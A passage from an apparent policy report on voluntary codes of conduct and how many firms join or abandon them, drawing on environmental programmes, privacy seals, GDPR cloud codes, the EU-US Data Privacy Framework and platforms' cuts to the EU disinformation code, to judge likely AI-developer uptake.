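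*Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) followed 132 large shareholder-owned utilities. Of these, 62 signed at a launch ceremony with Vice President Al Gore in March 1995, 21 signed later and 49 never did, so 63% joined. The paper's model used each utility's characteristics to estimate its odds of joining early, joining late or staying out.

Delmas and Montes-Sancho's coefficients imply that belonging to the trade association multiplied the odds of joining early, rather than not at all, by 2.4. Being one of the four largest sellers of electricity in a state multiplied them by 2.8. They measured political pressure by the environmental voting record of each state's members of Congress, scored from 0 to 100. A score 20 points higher raised the odds by about a third.

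Both studies leave it unclear how much trade associations influenced firms' decisions to join. An association can persuade its members to join a programme, but firms that already favour collective action may be more likely to join both.

### Early and late joiners

The utilities that joined Climate Challenge late had little in common with those that joined at the launch. They faced no more political pressure than the utilities that stayed out, and they had invested less in pollution controls than either group. Some may have joined because staying out had become embarrassing. Nine months after the launch ceremony, a non-profit group put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. In October 1996 the Department of Energy announced that members had promised cuts equal to almost half of what the United States had pledged in 1992. A utility joining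 late could reasonably assume that the programme would look successful whatever that utility did.

Delmas and Montes-Sancho found that early joiners emitted significantly less carbon dioxide per unit of electricity than non-participants between 1996 and 2000. Neither late joiners nor joiners as a whole differed significantly from non-participants.

The size of the early joiners' improvement is doubtful. Delmas and Montes-Sancho give the example of an average utility whose emissions fall from 0.69 to 0.204 tons per megawatt-hour, which they call a relative decrease of 14.1%. The fall is actually 70%, and dividing that by five years gives 14.1%. The example also compares a utility certain to join early with one that had no chance of doing so, a wider gap than exists between most real utilities.

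More seriously, the model does not control for each utility's emission rate before the programme, and early joiners may have been cleaner from the start. The study also had only 21 late joiners, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement among them.

Some further evidence comes from WasteWise, an EPA programme for reducing solid waste. Members were supposed to report their results every year, but the EPA did not penalise those that failed to, and only about 150 reported in 1999. Delmas and Keller (2005), in *Free riding in voluntary environmental programs*, surveyed all 947 members and received 106 replies. Organisations that had joined in 1999 were less likely to report than those that had joined in 1994, the programme's first year. Organisations that said they had joined because membership was free were also less likely to report, while those with support from the chief executive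 were more likely to.

This is weak evidence that early and late joiners differ in general. Members that joined between 1995 and 1998 did not differ significantly from the first group, and those that joined in 1999 had little time to file an annual report before the survey went out that December. The respondents were also unusually diligent, since 64 of the 106 filed reports.

Neither Climate Challenge nor WasteWise penalised members for breaking their promises, so firms could easily sign without keeping them. When a code has no checks, a late signature may therefore be weaker evidence of a firm's conduct than one collected at launch.

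### Demanding programmes with few members

The EPA's Performance Track programme, which had stricter entry conditions, had only 548 member facilities in October 2008, after eight years of recruitment. About 5,600 US facilities met one of the conditions by holding a certificate under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, and about 65,000 had a clean enough legal record to meet another. Membership was equal to about 10% of the first group and under 1% of the second. Nobody counted the facilities that met every condition, so the share of eligible facilities that joined is unknown.

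The rewards for joining were small. According to Coglianese and Nash, the EPA valued the main regulatory relief it offered at about $1,350 a year for the average member. About half of the members held no major environmental permit, so recognition was probably a bigger reason for many of them to join than regulatory relief.

The waivers under Project XL were worth much more to some firms. Intel used one to avoid 30 to 50 permit reviews a year at a chip factory in Arizona, which saved it millions of dollars, so an application costing several hundred thousand dollars could easily be worthwhile. Few other companies came forward. President Clinton had said there would be 50 agreements within a year, but reaching that number took five years, and by then about half of the members were public bodies such as cities and post offices.

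These figures show how many members each programme had, but they don't compare members with similar firms that stayed out. In a wider comparison, Coglianese and Nash scored 29 EPA programmes from 1 to 3 for the strictness of their entry conditions and for their benefits. Nearly all offered the same basic publicity and advice, so the finding that larger benefits come with stricter entry depends on a handful of programmes.

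### Privacy seals and online advertising

Privacy schemes on the early internet are closer to AI codes in subject, but the data on them are poorer. TRUSTe was a private body that let websites display a seal if they met its privacy standards. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Edelman argued that lax standards would attract untrustworthy sites. If the check is easy to pass, a dubious site may want the seal more than a site that people already trust. A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites obtain it more often than untrustworthy ones.

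Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* compared websites that had a TRUSTe seal with those that did not, using a sample of more than 500,000 popular sites. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed. The software also installed the programs that sites offered and looked for spyware. Edelman reported that 5.4% of the sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The difference remained after he allowed for each site's popularity and, roughly, its type. Sites with BBBOnline, a stricter rival seal, did better.

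Most sites with the TRUSTe seal still passed SiteAdvisor's tests. Those tests also checked for different things than TRUSTe's rules did, so a site could send its users excessive email and still qualify for the seal. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Edelman's comparison could still hold, because a body can reject some applicants and still certify a group that is worse than average.

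According to Edelman, reputable companies founded TRUSTe because they preferred private certification to the rules the FTC was threatening, and sites with more controversial practices joined later. This resembles the difference between early and late joiners in Climate Challenge, though Edelman's account is a history of the scheme, not a statistical result.

The Network Advertising Initiative (NAI), whose code figured in Google's 2012 settlement with the FTC, also began under the threat of regulation. Online advertising companies formed it around the time the FTC started to examine how they tracked people across websites. In July 2000 the FTC endorsed the group's principles but asked Congress for a law to back them up.

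In *The Network Advertising Initiative*, a critical report for the privacy group World Privacy Forum, Dixon (2007) used archived web pages to reconstruct the initiative's membership. Dixon counted 12 members in November 2000, five a year later, and two in both 2002 and 2003. The World Privacy Forum (2011) says the FTC had lost interest in regulating privacy by 2003.

These dates fit the claim that membership followed the threat of a law, but they don't establish it. Many internet companies merged or closed when the dot-com boom ended in those years, which would have shortened the list even if no member had chosen to leave. Full membership had recovered to about ten by July 2007. In 2025 the NAI announced that its self-regulation would shift towards promoting compliance with the law.

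Another privacy scheme, which the World Privacy Forum calls the IRSG, closed in September 2001, about four years after it began. The Forum says the threat of regulation had faded by then, but the IRSG said it closed because new legislation had made its principles unnecessary. A voluntary code can therefore lose its purpose when a law is passed, as well as when the threat of one fades.

The NAI's early uptake rate depends heavily on what it is measured against. The World Privacy Forum records that in 2000 the FTC said members made up more than 90% of the network advertising industry by revenue and advertisements served. Yet the Forum concluded that the group had probably never represented a majority of the industry, quoting an industry expert who in 2007 counted about ten full members among at least 50 companies. The membership list could also mislead, because from 2002 the NAI admitted associate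 members who did not have to follow its principles. Associates outnumbered full members in 2005 and 2006, and in 2005 they included TRUSTe, which was responsible for enforcing the NAI's code.

### Applying the results to fifteen AI developers

The three studies that modelled the decision to join can be compared directly:

| Factor | 33/50 | Climate Challenge (early joiners) | Metal finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
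| Size | Larger firms joined more | Larger firms joined more | No clear effect |
| Visibility | Weak effect of possible boycotts, none of selling to consumers | Leading sellers in a state joined more | No direct measure |
| Regulatory pressure | Past enforcement and inspections raised joining | Pro-environment members of Congress raised joining | Stricter state rules raised joining; the proposed rule did so only in the smaller sample |
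| Trade association ties | Not tested | Members joined more | Members joined much more |

Regulatory pressure appears in all three studies, in different forms. In 33/50 it was a firm's own record with inspectors, while for the utilities it was partly the politics of the states where they operated. The general chance of an AI law would be the same for every developer in a country, so measuring it would not capture such differences. It would be more useful to know which developers already face investigations, or which would have to change most under a proposed law.

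The panel of 15 developers is too small for this kind of statistical analysis. Suppose six of the eight best-known developers signed a code and only two of the other seven did (75% against 29%). If fame made no difference to which eight signed, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in ten. Separating the effect of fame from those of size, nationality and business model would need far more firms.

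The panel also varies less than the samples in these studies. The 33/50 invitations went to thousands of companies, most of which the public had never heard of, whereas nearly every developer on the panel is well known in its industry. Visibility may help explain why well-known companies sign more often than obscure ones, but it is less useful for explaining why one such company signs and another refuses. Size is also harder to use as a predictor, since a developer with few employees can have one of the most widely used models. All the environmental studies concern companies operating under US regulators, so they provide little evidence of how a Chinese developer would respond to a European code.

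In codes that governments offer directly to AI developers, the closest equivalent to trade association ties may be taking part in the drafting. The early joiners of Climate Challenge had spent more than a year negotiating its terms, and the metal finishers' association had helped to design the programme that its members joined. If Gold's source is right that Zuckerberg helped to shape the White House accord, Meta's signature fits the same pattern. A developer that has influenced a code has probably removed the terms it most disliked, so involvement in drafting may predict signing better than company size does.

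## Uptake of data protection and cloud codes

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, so firms have had much longer to join its codes than to join those tied to the AI Act, but few have. The EU Cloud Code of Conduct has only 23 member firms, though they include several of the world's largest software companies. By contrast, thousands of American companies have joined another voluntary scheme, also under the GDPR, that lets them receive personal data from Europe.

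### Thirty approved codes

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, keeps the official register of codes. The register, *Codes of conduct*, has 39 entries, but about eight only set requirements for accrediting monitoring bodies, and a German code for credit agencies appears twice. That leaves 30 approved codes, including two Spanish codes from the map in *GDPR codes of conduct* (2026) by CNIL, the French data protection authority.

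Three of the codes are transnational, two for cloud services and one for contractors in clinical research. The other 27 are national codes from eleven countries, including six from Austria. Sixteen EU members have no national code. Most of the national codes have little to do with technology firms. They include codes for Danish parish councils, Italian job agencies, Polish hospitals and a Portuguese port authority. Of the national codes, only the Dutch Data Pro Code and an Austrian code for internet providers mainly concern digital businesses.

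The table gives dates for half of the 30, mostly from the EDPB's entries. The Spanish date is the day Spain's authority published the code, according to JD Supra's *AEPD approves code of conduct*.

| Year | Codes |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Austrian direct marketers (August), Austrian bookkeepers (November) |
| 2021 | EU Cloud Code of Conduct (May), Danish parish councils (June), Austrian insurance brokers (August), Austrian electricity networks (October) |
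| 2022 | A group of Portuguese municipalities (January), Spanish clinical trials (February), the Douro ports in Portugal (March), small Polish medical facilities (December) |
| 2024 | Italian job agencies (January), Italian telemarketing (March) |
| 2025 | Austrian internet providers (January), Luxembourg temporary work agencies (August) |
| 2026 | French retailers (February) |

In its July 2024 review of the GDPR, published by the Council of the EU, the Commission counted only eight codes, two of them EU-wide and six national. Most of the rise from eight to 30 in just over two years is probably not real growth. Eleven of the national codes in the table are older than the review, so the Commission's count was too low, perhaps because some countries were slow to register their codes. Only three codes in the table came after the review. The third transnational code, for clinical research, was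 also close to approval by then, since the EDPB gave its opinion on it in June 2024.

The number of codes doesn't measure how many firms have joined them. A trade association may spend years getting a code approved and then recruit hundreds of members or hardly any. Measuring uptake requires a list of members, and the EU Cloud code has a public one.

### Who joined the cloud codes

Cloud companies have two codes to choose from. The EU Cloud Code of Conduct covers business cloud services in which the provider is a "processor", meaning it handles personal data on a customer's behalf. The Belgian data protection authority approved it on 20 May 2021, according to JD Supra's *First EU-wide Codes of Conduct for Cloud services*. The other code, from the trade association Cloud Infrastructure Service Providers Europe (CISPE), covers only infrastructure, the rented computing power and storage on which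 customers run their own software.

In November 2026, the EU Cloud CoC's *List of adherent services* had 36 entries from 23 firms, and ten of the entries were from the German software company SAP. One entry can cover many services. In *Celebrating Achievements and Collaboration in 2025*, SCOPE Europe, which owns and monitors the code, counted more than 1,750 services by the end of that year. That is about 76 per firm, so the total probably reflects the long product lists of a few big providers.

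The code has several levels of assurance. At Level 3, outside audits cover everything the code requires. At Level 2, they cover part of it, and SCOPE Europe, the monitor, also examines evidence itself. Of the 36 entries, 33 are at Level 2 and three are at Level 3, two from Cisco and one from Fabasoft, an Austrian software company. Most providers have to renew about once a year. For its latest report on Microsoft, *Verification of Declaration of Adherence* (2026), SCOPE Europe selected some of the code's controls for in-depth assessment.

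Each entry has a reference number that begins with a year, apparently the year in which the firm first declared it. By that measure, recruitment has almost stopped:

| Year of first declaration | Firms on the current list |
|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | 5 |
| 2021 | 5 |
| 2022 | 5 |
| 2023 | 3 |
| 2024 | 3 |
| 2025 | 2 |
| 2026 (to November) | 0 |

The first five firms, including Google and Alibaba, joined before the Belgian authority approved the code, when membership had no legal effect. They may have expected approval or wanted something to show customers. The two entries from 2026 belong to Salesforce and SAP, which were already members.

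The table omits firms that joined and later left, so more firms may have joined in the early years than it shows. T-Systems, a German IT company, had a declaration valid until March 2026, according to SCOPE Europe (2025), but is no longer on the list. The list marks another firm's overdue renewal as "in progress" but has no such note for T-Systems. Evidently, a firm can leave a code like this without an announcement by letting its declaration expire.

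Four of the 15 AI developers on the panel (27%) have joined the EU Cloud code: Alibaba, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Among the five panel members that run large general cloud businesses, the rate is 80%. The fifth is Amazon, whose cloud division has used the CISPE code instead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral have not joined, though they presumably could, since they sell AI services to businesses and probably act as processors for many of them.

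Alibaba is a member, although no Chinese company on the panel signed the GPAI Code. Its cloud subsidiary in Singapore has European business customers who must choose processors that comply with the GDPR. Having a Chinese parent company evidently doesn't prevent a firm from joining a European code if joining could increase its sales.

The fees are small for firms of this size. EU Cloud CoC's *Are you a CSA Corporate or STAR Registry Member?* lists a large company's fees as €16,000 for its first declaration and €15,000 for each renewal, for up to 15 related services. Five years of code membership would then cost €76,000. These prices are for members of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, so others may pay more. Preparing the evidence and paying for outside audits probably cost much more than the fee.

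CISPE offers providers a cheaper, temporary option. A provider can assess its own service and list it as a "Candidate to the Code" for up to 12 months, according to CISPE's *Public Register*. To become a full member, it needs written confirmation from a monitoring body that the service follows the code. CNIL accredited three such bodies between June and October 2021: EY CertifyPoint, Bureau Veritas and the French testing laboratory LNE.

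### Why there are so few codes and members

Many of the complaints about GDPR codes come from organisations that write or monitor them. The Commission's 2024 review repeats several of these complaints but attributes them to "stakeholders", so the review is not independent confirmation. SCOPE Europe had sent the Commission its views, and in *Echoes of Synergy* it welcomed how many of them appeared in the review.

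Slow approval is the most common complaint. According to the review, stakeholders also found that data protection authorities took little interest and that approvals stalled while the authorities wrote guidelines on the same questions. The Commission agreed that clear timelines were needed. SCOPE Europe's parent organisation, the German self-regulation association SRIW, objected in *Report on the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) that even an editorial change to a transnational code might have to go through the EDPB. It wanted authorities to approve a code unless they could identify a conflict with the law.

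The experience of FEDMA, a marketing trade body from outside that group, fits the complaint. FEDMA was developing a transnational code in October 2021 (FEDMA, 2021), but five years later none of the three transnational codes is FEDMA's. The approval process may not be the only reason, since FEDMA also had doubts about what a code's owner would gain.

Approval is not always the last step either. EDPB's *Alliance du Commerce* (2026) records that CNIL approved the French retailers' code on 12 February 2026 but did not accredit its monitoring body until 5 May.

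The need for a monitoring body is a second obstacle. SRIW argued that the criteria for accrediting one differ from country to country, but this may be a minor problem, because SCOPE Europe described the criteria as "in principle, aligned" and the remaining differences as "rather formal" in *5th Anniversary GDPR Developing Codes of Conduct and Monitoring at scale*. The running costs are probably more important. SCOPE Europe can spread them over 23 firms, many of them large, and it uses much the same procedures for the Dutch Data Pro Code. An association of small firms has no member like Microsoft to help pay. It can set up an internal monitor instead, as Austria's internet providers did, but it still has to meet the accreditation requirements.

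Private codes need a monitor, but public bodies are exempt from this rule. According to the EDPB's register, at least four of the 27 national codes belong to public bodies and have no monitor. The exemption may be part of the reason these codes exist. SCOPE Europe has a mixed interest in the rule because it bears the cost of accreditation as a monitor but would have no business without the requirement.

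Joining also gives firms little legal protection, because members are not presumed compliant or guaranteed a lower fine. SRIW asked the Commission to clarify that membership always counts in a firm's favour, which suggests that firms cannot yet rely on this. SRIW would gain from such a change, but the regulation's text supports its description of the problem.

The last obstacle is competition from other ways of showing compliance, especially certificates under standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A provider can show an ISO certificate for information security to customers anywhere in the world, whereas a GDPR code matters mainly to customers under European law. The evidence that this competition reduces membership is indirect. Every entry on the EU Cloud list relies on outside audits for at least part of its proof, so members use the code in addition to such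 audits. A smaller provider might reasonably stop at the ISO certificate if its customers ask for nothing more, but it is unknown how many do.

Firms can also use standard contract clauses, which the Commission published in 2021 for customers and their processors. The clauses are free and need no monitor. According to the Commission's review, mainly smaller companies use them, while larger ones tend to prefer their own wording. Smaller companies would also find a code's fees and audits hardest to afford.

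### The SWIPO codes and the Data Act

Cloud companies also had a chance to write their own rules for switching between providers, which affected their revenue more directly. Customers often find it expensive to move their data from one cloud provider to another. In 2018 the EU adopted a regulation on the free flow of non-personal data, which encouraged providers to write codes that would make switching easier. An industry working group called SWIPO (Switching Cloud Providers and Porting Data) wrote two, one for infrastructure and one for software. Providers had until May 2020 to implement them, and the European Commission was to evaluate the results before November 2022.

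The codes were pledges, but they included a complaints process for customers. The threat of regulation was also unusually explicit, because the evaluation had a deadline from the start.

Few providers declared their services under the codes. In recital 79 of the Data Act, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI* reproduces, the EU's legislators gave "limited uptake" as a reason for replacing the codes with binding rules. The recital gives no number of services, so it is unclear how many declarations would have been enough.

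The law firm Pinsent Masons considers the decision premature. It argues that the Commission began work on the Data Act when it should have been evaluating the codes, and that the pandemic had made those years atypical. The timing supports part of this argument, since the Commission proposed the law in February 2022, nine months before the evaluation was due and less than two years after the codes' own deadline. But the Commission's impact assessment for the Data Act has an annex with a preliminary assessment of the codes, and the Commission's *Impact assessment report and support studies* lists a study containing three independent legal assessments.

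The Data Act applies to every provider with cloud customers in the EU, whether or not it had declared anything under SWIPO. Providers must remove barriers to switching and state in the contract that the customer has a right to move its data. They must also stop charging for the move by January 2027, according to Lindahl's *New requirements for cloud portability in the EU Data Act*. There are exceptions for test versions and tailored services.

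The decision rule can explain why so few providers signed. Signing would have made it easier for their customers to leave, and a provider that stayed out could free-ride on its rivals' signatures. The law then arrived so slowly that providers could still charge some switching fees more than six years after SWIPO's deadline, so even a firm that expected legislation could gain by waiting.

SWIPO is therefore evidence against the idea that an explicit threat is enough to get many firms to sign a code. Regulators had set a date for judging the codes but no target for uptake, so no provider could know whether its own signature would make a difference.

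### Thousands of members for data transfers

A company needs a legal basis to send personal data out of the EU. JD Supra noted that neither cloud code provided one when it was approved, and the EU Cloud CoC's module for such transfers was still in development in 2025. Under a separate scheme between the EU and the United States, an American firm can certify to the US Department of Commerce that it follows a set of privacy principles. European companies may then send it personal data without special contract clauses.

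The current version is the Data Privacy Framework, in force since July 2023. It replaced a similar scheme called Privacy Shield, which the EU's Court of Justice struck down in 2020.

The US Commerce Department expects about 4,575 companies to self-certify under the Data Privacy Framework and estimates that each will spend about 40 minutes doing so, according to PolicyRisk's *Commerce Seeks Renewal of EU Data Privacy Certifications* (2026). This number is a forecast of filings and also covers transfers from Britain and Switzerland. *Data Privacy Framework (DPF)*, a guide from the compliance vendor Compliance Kit, puts the number of certified companies at about 3,500 in April 2026, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Salesforce. The vendor's figure is less reliable, but by either figure the framework has over 150 times as many members as the EU Cloud code.

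No law requires an American firm to join the framework, but a firm can't use it without joining. EDPB (2026) instructs European customers to check that a firm is on Commerce's public list before they send it any data. The list also names firms that have been removed and gives the reason. A firm whose membership lapses could therefore lose business immediately, whereas few customers may notice when a firm drops off the list of a cloud code.

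The 40 minutes cover only the filing. A firm must also bring its privacy policy into line with the principles. Some firms pay for help from organisations such as BBB National Programs, which also assesses complaints (*Data Privacy Framework Services Procedure Report 2025-2026*, 2026). Firms can join without a monitoring body approving their conduct. The main check comes afterwards from the FTC, which can treat a false claim of membership as deception.

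The Supreme Court recently put that check in question when it ruled against the FTC's independence from the president in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The European privacy group noyb sees major implications for the framework, in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*. EU and US officials disagree and regard the framework as safe, as Duball (2026) reported in November in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, but they run it, so their confidence is weak evidence. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025, as Wery (2025) reports in *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*, but a further challenge is pending before the Court of Justice.

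The scheme is an exception to Coglianese and Nash's pattern, in which regulators make entry harder as they increase the reward, because it offers a large reward and is easy to join. The political pressure they describe persists, but critics who might have demanded stricter screening have instead challenged the whole scheme in court. They have won twice, against Privacy Shield and its predecessor, and each time members lost the legal benefit at once, even if they had kept every promise.

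### Legal benefit against cost

The three kinds of scheme differ in several ways at once:

| Scheme | What joining changes in law | Main cost to the firm | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cloud code | Counts as evidence of GDPR compliance | Audits, evidence and about €16,000 in fees | 23 firms |
| SWIPO codes | Nothing | Customers can leave more easily | Few |
| Data Privacy Framework | Allows transfers from the EU without other safeguards | A short filing and changes to privacy policy | About 3,500 to 4,600 firms |

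The EU Cloud code also has fewer potential members, because only cloud providers can join it, while companies of every kind receive personal data from Europe. That is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If just one in twenty of the 4,575 expected filers sold cloud services to businesses, about 230 could join the code, ten times its present membership.

The framework's stronger legal benefit is one likely reason for the difference, and being cheap to join is another. These records don't show how much each contributes, because the framework has both. A firm that stays out of the EU Cloud code loses one piece of evidence among many. Without the framework, a firm has to negotiate contract clauses or find some other basis for each transfer, and its customers may prefer a rival that has already certified.

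Cost seems to matter less to the largest firms. Four of the panel's five big cloud companies joined the EU Cloud code even though its legal benefit is weak, and some joined before it had any legal benefit. They already paid for audits and had large European customers to reassure. Far fewer of the small and medium-sized providers have joined, for whom the same fixed costs are a larger share of revenue.

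The GPAI Code offers much the same legal benefit as the GDPR codes, but a developer can sign it by email without paying a fee or hiring a monitor. Those savings are trivial for a frontier developer, and the content of the commitments should matter much more. The cloud companies accepted a code that mostly required them to document what they already did, and largely ignored one that would have made it easier for customers to leave.

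## How platforms joined, cut back and left the EU disinformation code

The EU's disinformation code lets researchers compare the measures a firm accepted in different years, whereas the public list of a cloud code shows little more than which firms have joined. The disinformation code was a pledge until July 2025, when it became tied to the Digital Services Act. The main platforms had signed before then and could revise their promises as the change approached, so their revisions show how firms respond when an existing promise is about to gain legal weight.

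### Signatories from 2018 to 2026

In April 2018 the Commission warned that it might propose regulation if platforms did too little about disinformation. Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising trade bodies signed the first code that October. Microsoft joined in 2019 and TikTok in 2020. The Commission asked for stronger commitments in 2021, and 34 signatories agreed to a much more detailed code in June 2022. The new code covers advertising revenue for disinformation sites, political advertising, fake accounts, data for researchers and cooperation with fact-checkers.

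Membership has since stayed at around 40. A European Commission list from after Twitter's exit names 43 organisations besides Google. The code had 40 members in January 2025, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*. QuotaClimat, a French group that monitors media coverage of climate, joined in October 2026 at the Commission's invitation.

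Most of these signatories are fact-checkers, campaign groups, research organisations and advertising bodies. They have less to lose by signing than a platform does, and they gain access to the platforms. Torrente (2026) writes in *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA* that the code is the only way for many civil society groups to deal directly with the large platforms.

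Counting only large platforms gives a more useful uptake rate. In April 2023 the Commission published its first list of very large services under the Act. Seven companies on the list ran a social network, a video platform or a search engine: Google, Meta, Microsoft, Pinterest, Snap, TikTok and Twitter. This count leaves out shops, app stores, maps and Wikipedia. Five of the seven had signed the code (71%), and Twitter's exit a month later reduced that to four (57%). The same four were still filing reports in 2026, so the uptake rate doesn't reflect the commitments they had dropped in the meantime.

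### Twitter's exit and the fine on X

Twitter, now called X, left the code in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought the company. The change of owner is the obvious explanation, but Twitter also gave up little by leaving then. The Digital Services Act had already passed, so staying could no longer help prevent a law, and the code did not yet bring any legal benefit. Platforms that stayed could expect such a benefit later, because the preamble of the 2022 code stated the aim of turning it into a code of conduct under the Act.

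The Act's duties applied to X whether or not it had signed the code. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 18 December 2023 and fined it €120 million on 5 December 2025 (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). This was the first fine under the Act. The grounds were a breach of transparency duties, a misleading "blue checkmark" for supposedly verified accounts, and a failure to give researchers access to public data (BSS, 2026, *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations*).

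X was not fined for leaving the code. The code has a chapter on helping researchers, so X might have avoided part of the fine if it had kept all the code's commitments. But it could also have stayed in the code, ignored that chapter and broken the law in the same way.

X appealed in February 2026. In July the Commission accepted X's plan to correct the violations and gave the company six months to carry it out, with an independent audit. By then X had relabelled its "verified" users as "premium". In September the US Justice Department asked the EU's General Court for permission to support X's appeal, and the Commission said it would defend its decision (Cook and Chan 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

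The 2023 investigation also covers how X handles information manipulation, the matter closest to the code, but the Commission had not completed that part of the investigation by July 2026. Another investigation, opened in early 2026, concerns Grok, the AI chatbot on X, which users had asked to undress real people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) treats that case as a test of whether the EU can enforce its existing rules.

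The Commission has also issued preliminary findings against companies that stayed in the code. In November 2026 it took the preliminary view that TikTok's recommendations break the Digital Services Act (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). On 3 December it reached a similar view about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can still reply before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

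The fine on X is poor evidence that leaving a code is expensive. The Commission imposed it two and a half years after X left the code, and could have fined a signatory for the same breaches.

### What the platforms dropped in January 2025

On 22 January 2025 the Commission published new subscription documents from Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, which were to apply once the code became part of the Act. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin-based group that had signed the code in 2023, compared them with those from 2022. It counted the measures that each of eleven services had accepted, out of a possible 132 (the code's 128 plus four commitments that aren't divided into measures). In its first tally, *Analysis of CoP Commitments*, the total for all eleven services fell from 855 to 586, or 31%.

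| Service | Measures in 2022 | Measures in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Advertising | 49 | 21 | −57% |
| Bing Search | 75 | 34 | −55% |
| LinkedIn | 99 | 48 | −52% |
| Google Advertising | 69 | 42 | −39% |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| YouTube | 77 | 58 | −25% |
| Google Search | 70 | 55 | −21% |
| Instagram | 113 | 96 | −15% |
| Facebook | 112 | 96 | −14% |
| WhatsApp | 33 | 30 | −9% |
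| Messenger | 34 | 31 | −9% |

The 2022 figure for Google Advertising comes from the group's later brief. The first tally gave 79 because it counted 23 measures in a chapter that has only 13. The brief also lowers the 2025 counts for Bing and LinkedIn by one measure each. With these corrections, the overall fall is still 31%.

The count gives every measure equal weight, so an obligation to fund research counts the same as one to attend meetings. It also understates how much the platforms withdrew. Of the 132 measures, 33 concern running the code itself (reporting, a public website and a permanent task force), and platforms kept most of those. Without those 33 measures, the total fell by 44%, from 490 to 273.

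| Chapter | Measures in 2022, all services | Measures in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 73 | 26 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 105 | 47 | −55% |
| Support for researchers | 82 | 39 | −52% |
| Advertising placed beside disinformation | 73 | 45 | −38% |
| Tools for users | 110 | 74 | −33% |
| Fake accounts and other manipulation | 47 | 42 | −11% |

Google Search, YouTube, Bing and LinkedIn gave up every fact-checking measure they had accepted. Facebook, Instagram and TikTok held all 26 measures that remained. Every platform also dropped Commitment 27, which called for them to develop and fund an independent body to vet researchers who want access to data.

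### The reasons the companies published

Google wrote that the fact-checking commitments were not a "relevant, pertinent and practicable" way for Search and YouTube to reduce the risk of disinformation. It said both services offered users other ways to judge accuracy, but did not name them.

LinkedIn said that fact-checking was out of proportion to its risks. Democracy Reporting International found this hard to reconcile with LinkedIn's August 2024 risk assessment, which rated the risk of election misinformation as "high" and listed work with external fact-checkers among the safeguards. Bing's reason was that it doesn't host users' content. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), which represents over 60 fact-checking organisations, replied that the code has provisions written for search engines and that Microsoft had helped to negotiate them (EFCSN, *The Moment of Truth for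 the Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, 2025).

Google Advertising and TikTok each dropped all 24 of their political advertising measures, saying they do not allow political advertisements. Google had announced only in November 2024 that it would stop carrying them in the EU, because of a new EU regulation on political advertising. TikTok had banned them in 2019, three years before it accepted the same 24 measures, so the ban can't explain why it dropped the measures in 2025.

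The companies had a legal reason to call the measures irrelevant rather than, say, too expensive. Signing the code counts as reducing risk under the Act only if a platform accepts every relevant commitment. A platform that admitted fact-checking was relevant but refused it would therefore weaken its claim that signing counts. EFCSN argues that the companies' earlier reports, which presented fact-checking as central to their work, prove that it was relevant. It also points out that the code's preamble, which sets the condition about relevant commitments, doesn't mention proportionality, the reason LinkedIn gave.

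TikTok and Meta kept most of their fact-checking measures, but TikTok would honour its remaining ones only if similar services did the same. This condition was in effect its own version of the minimum-membership rule that Brau and Carraro studied, and EFCSN (2025) worried that platforms would now use one another's retreat to excuse their own. Meta said it would keep the fact-checking chapter under review in light of changes such as Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections to posts.

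### Legal weight, American politics or cost

The code's new legal status, the change of government in Washington and the cost of the commitments could each explain the cuts. The first two changes came too close together for the dates to show which mattered more. Donald Trump won the US election on 5 November 2024. On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Trump took office on 20 January, two days before the new documents appeared. The Commission endorsed the code as part of the Act on 13 February, and audits of the commitments became compulsory on 1 July.

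The companies revised their promises for the code's conversion into a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act. After the conversion, a platform with a negative audit finding would have one month to act on the auditor's recommendations. LinkedIn dropped measures on media literacy and safe design, citing "auditing challenges" and terms it considered vague. Democracy Reporting International finds this argument weak, because the code is more specific than the Act and therefore easier to audit. But auditors can also more easily catch a company breaking a specific promise, so a platform that was not keeping one would have more reason to drop it.

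But giving a code legal weight doesn't always drive firms away. In the same month, the same companies supported bringing the EU's hate speech code under the Act, according to Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments*. The pattern across services is also mixed. WhatsApp and Messenger, which in principle fell outside the Act, made the smallest cuts, but Microsoft Advertising, also not a designated very large platform, made the largest.

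The change of US administration explains the reservation that Meta attached to its promises better than it explains the companies' cuts. If companies had cut their promises to please the new administration, Meta should have cut the most, because Zuckerberg had publicly renounced fact-checking two weeks earlier. But Meta's four services made the four smallest cuts, and Facebook kept nine of its eleven fact-checking measures. Microsoft, which made no comparable announcement, gave up more than half of its measures. The election may still have mattered by making the companies expect weaker enforcement from Brussels.

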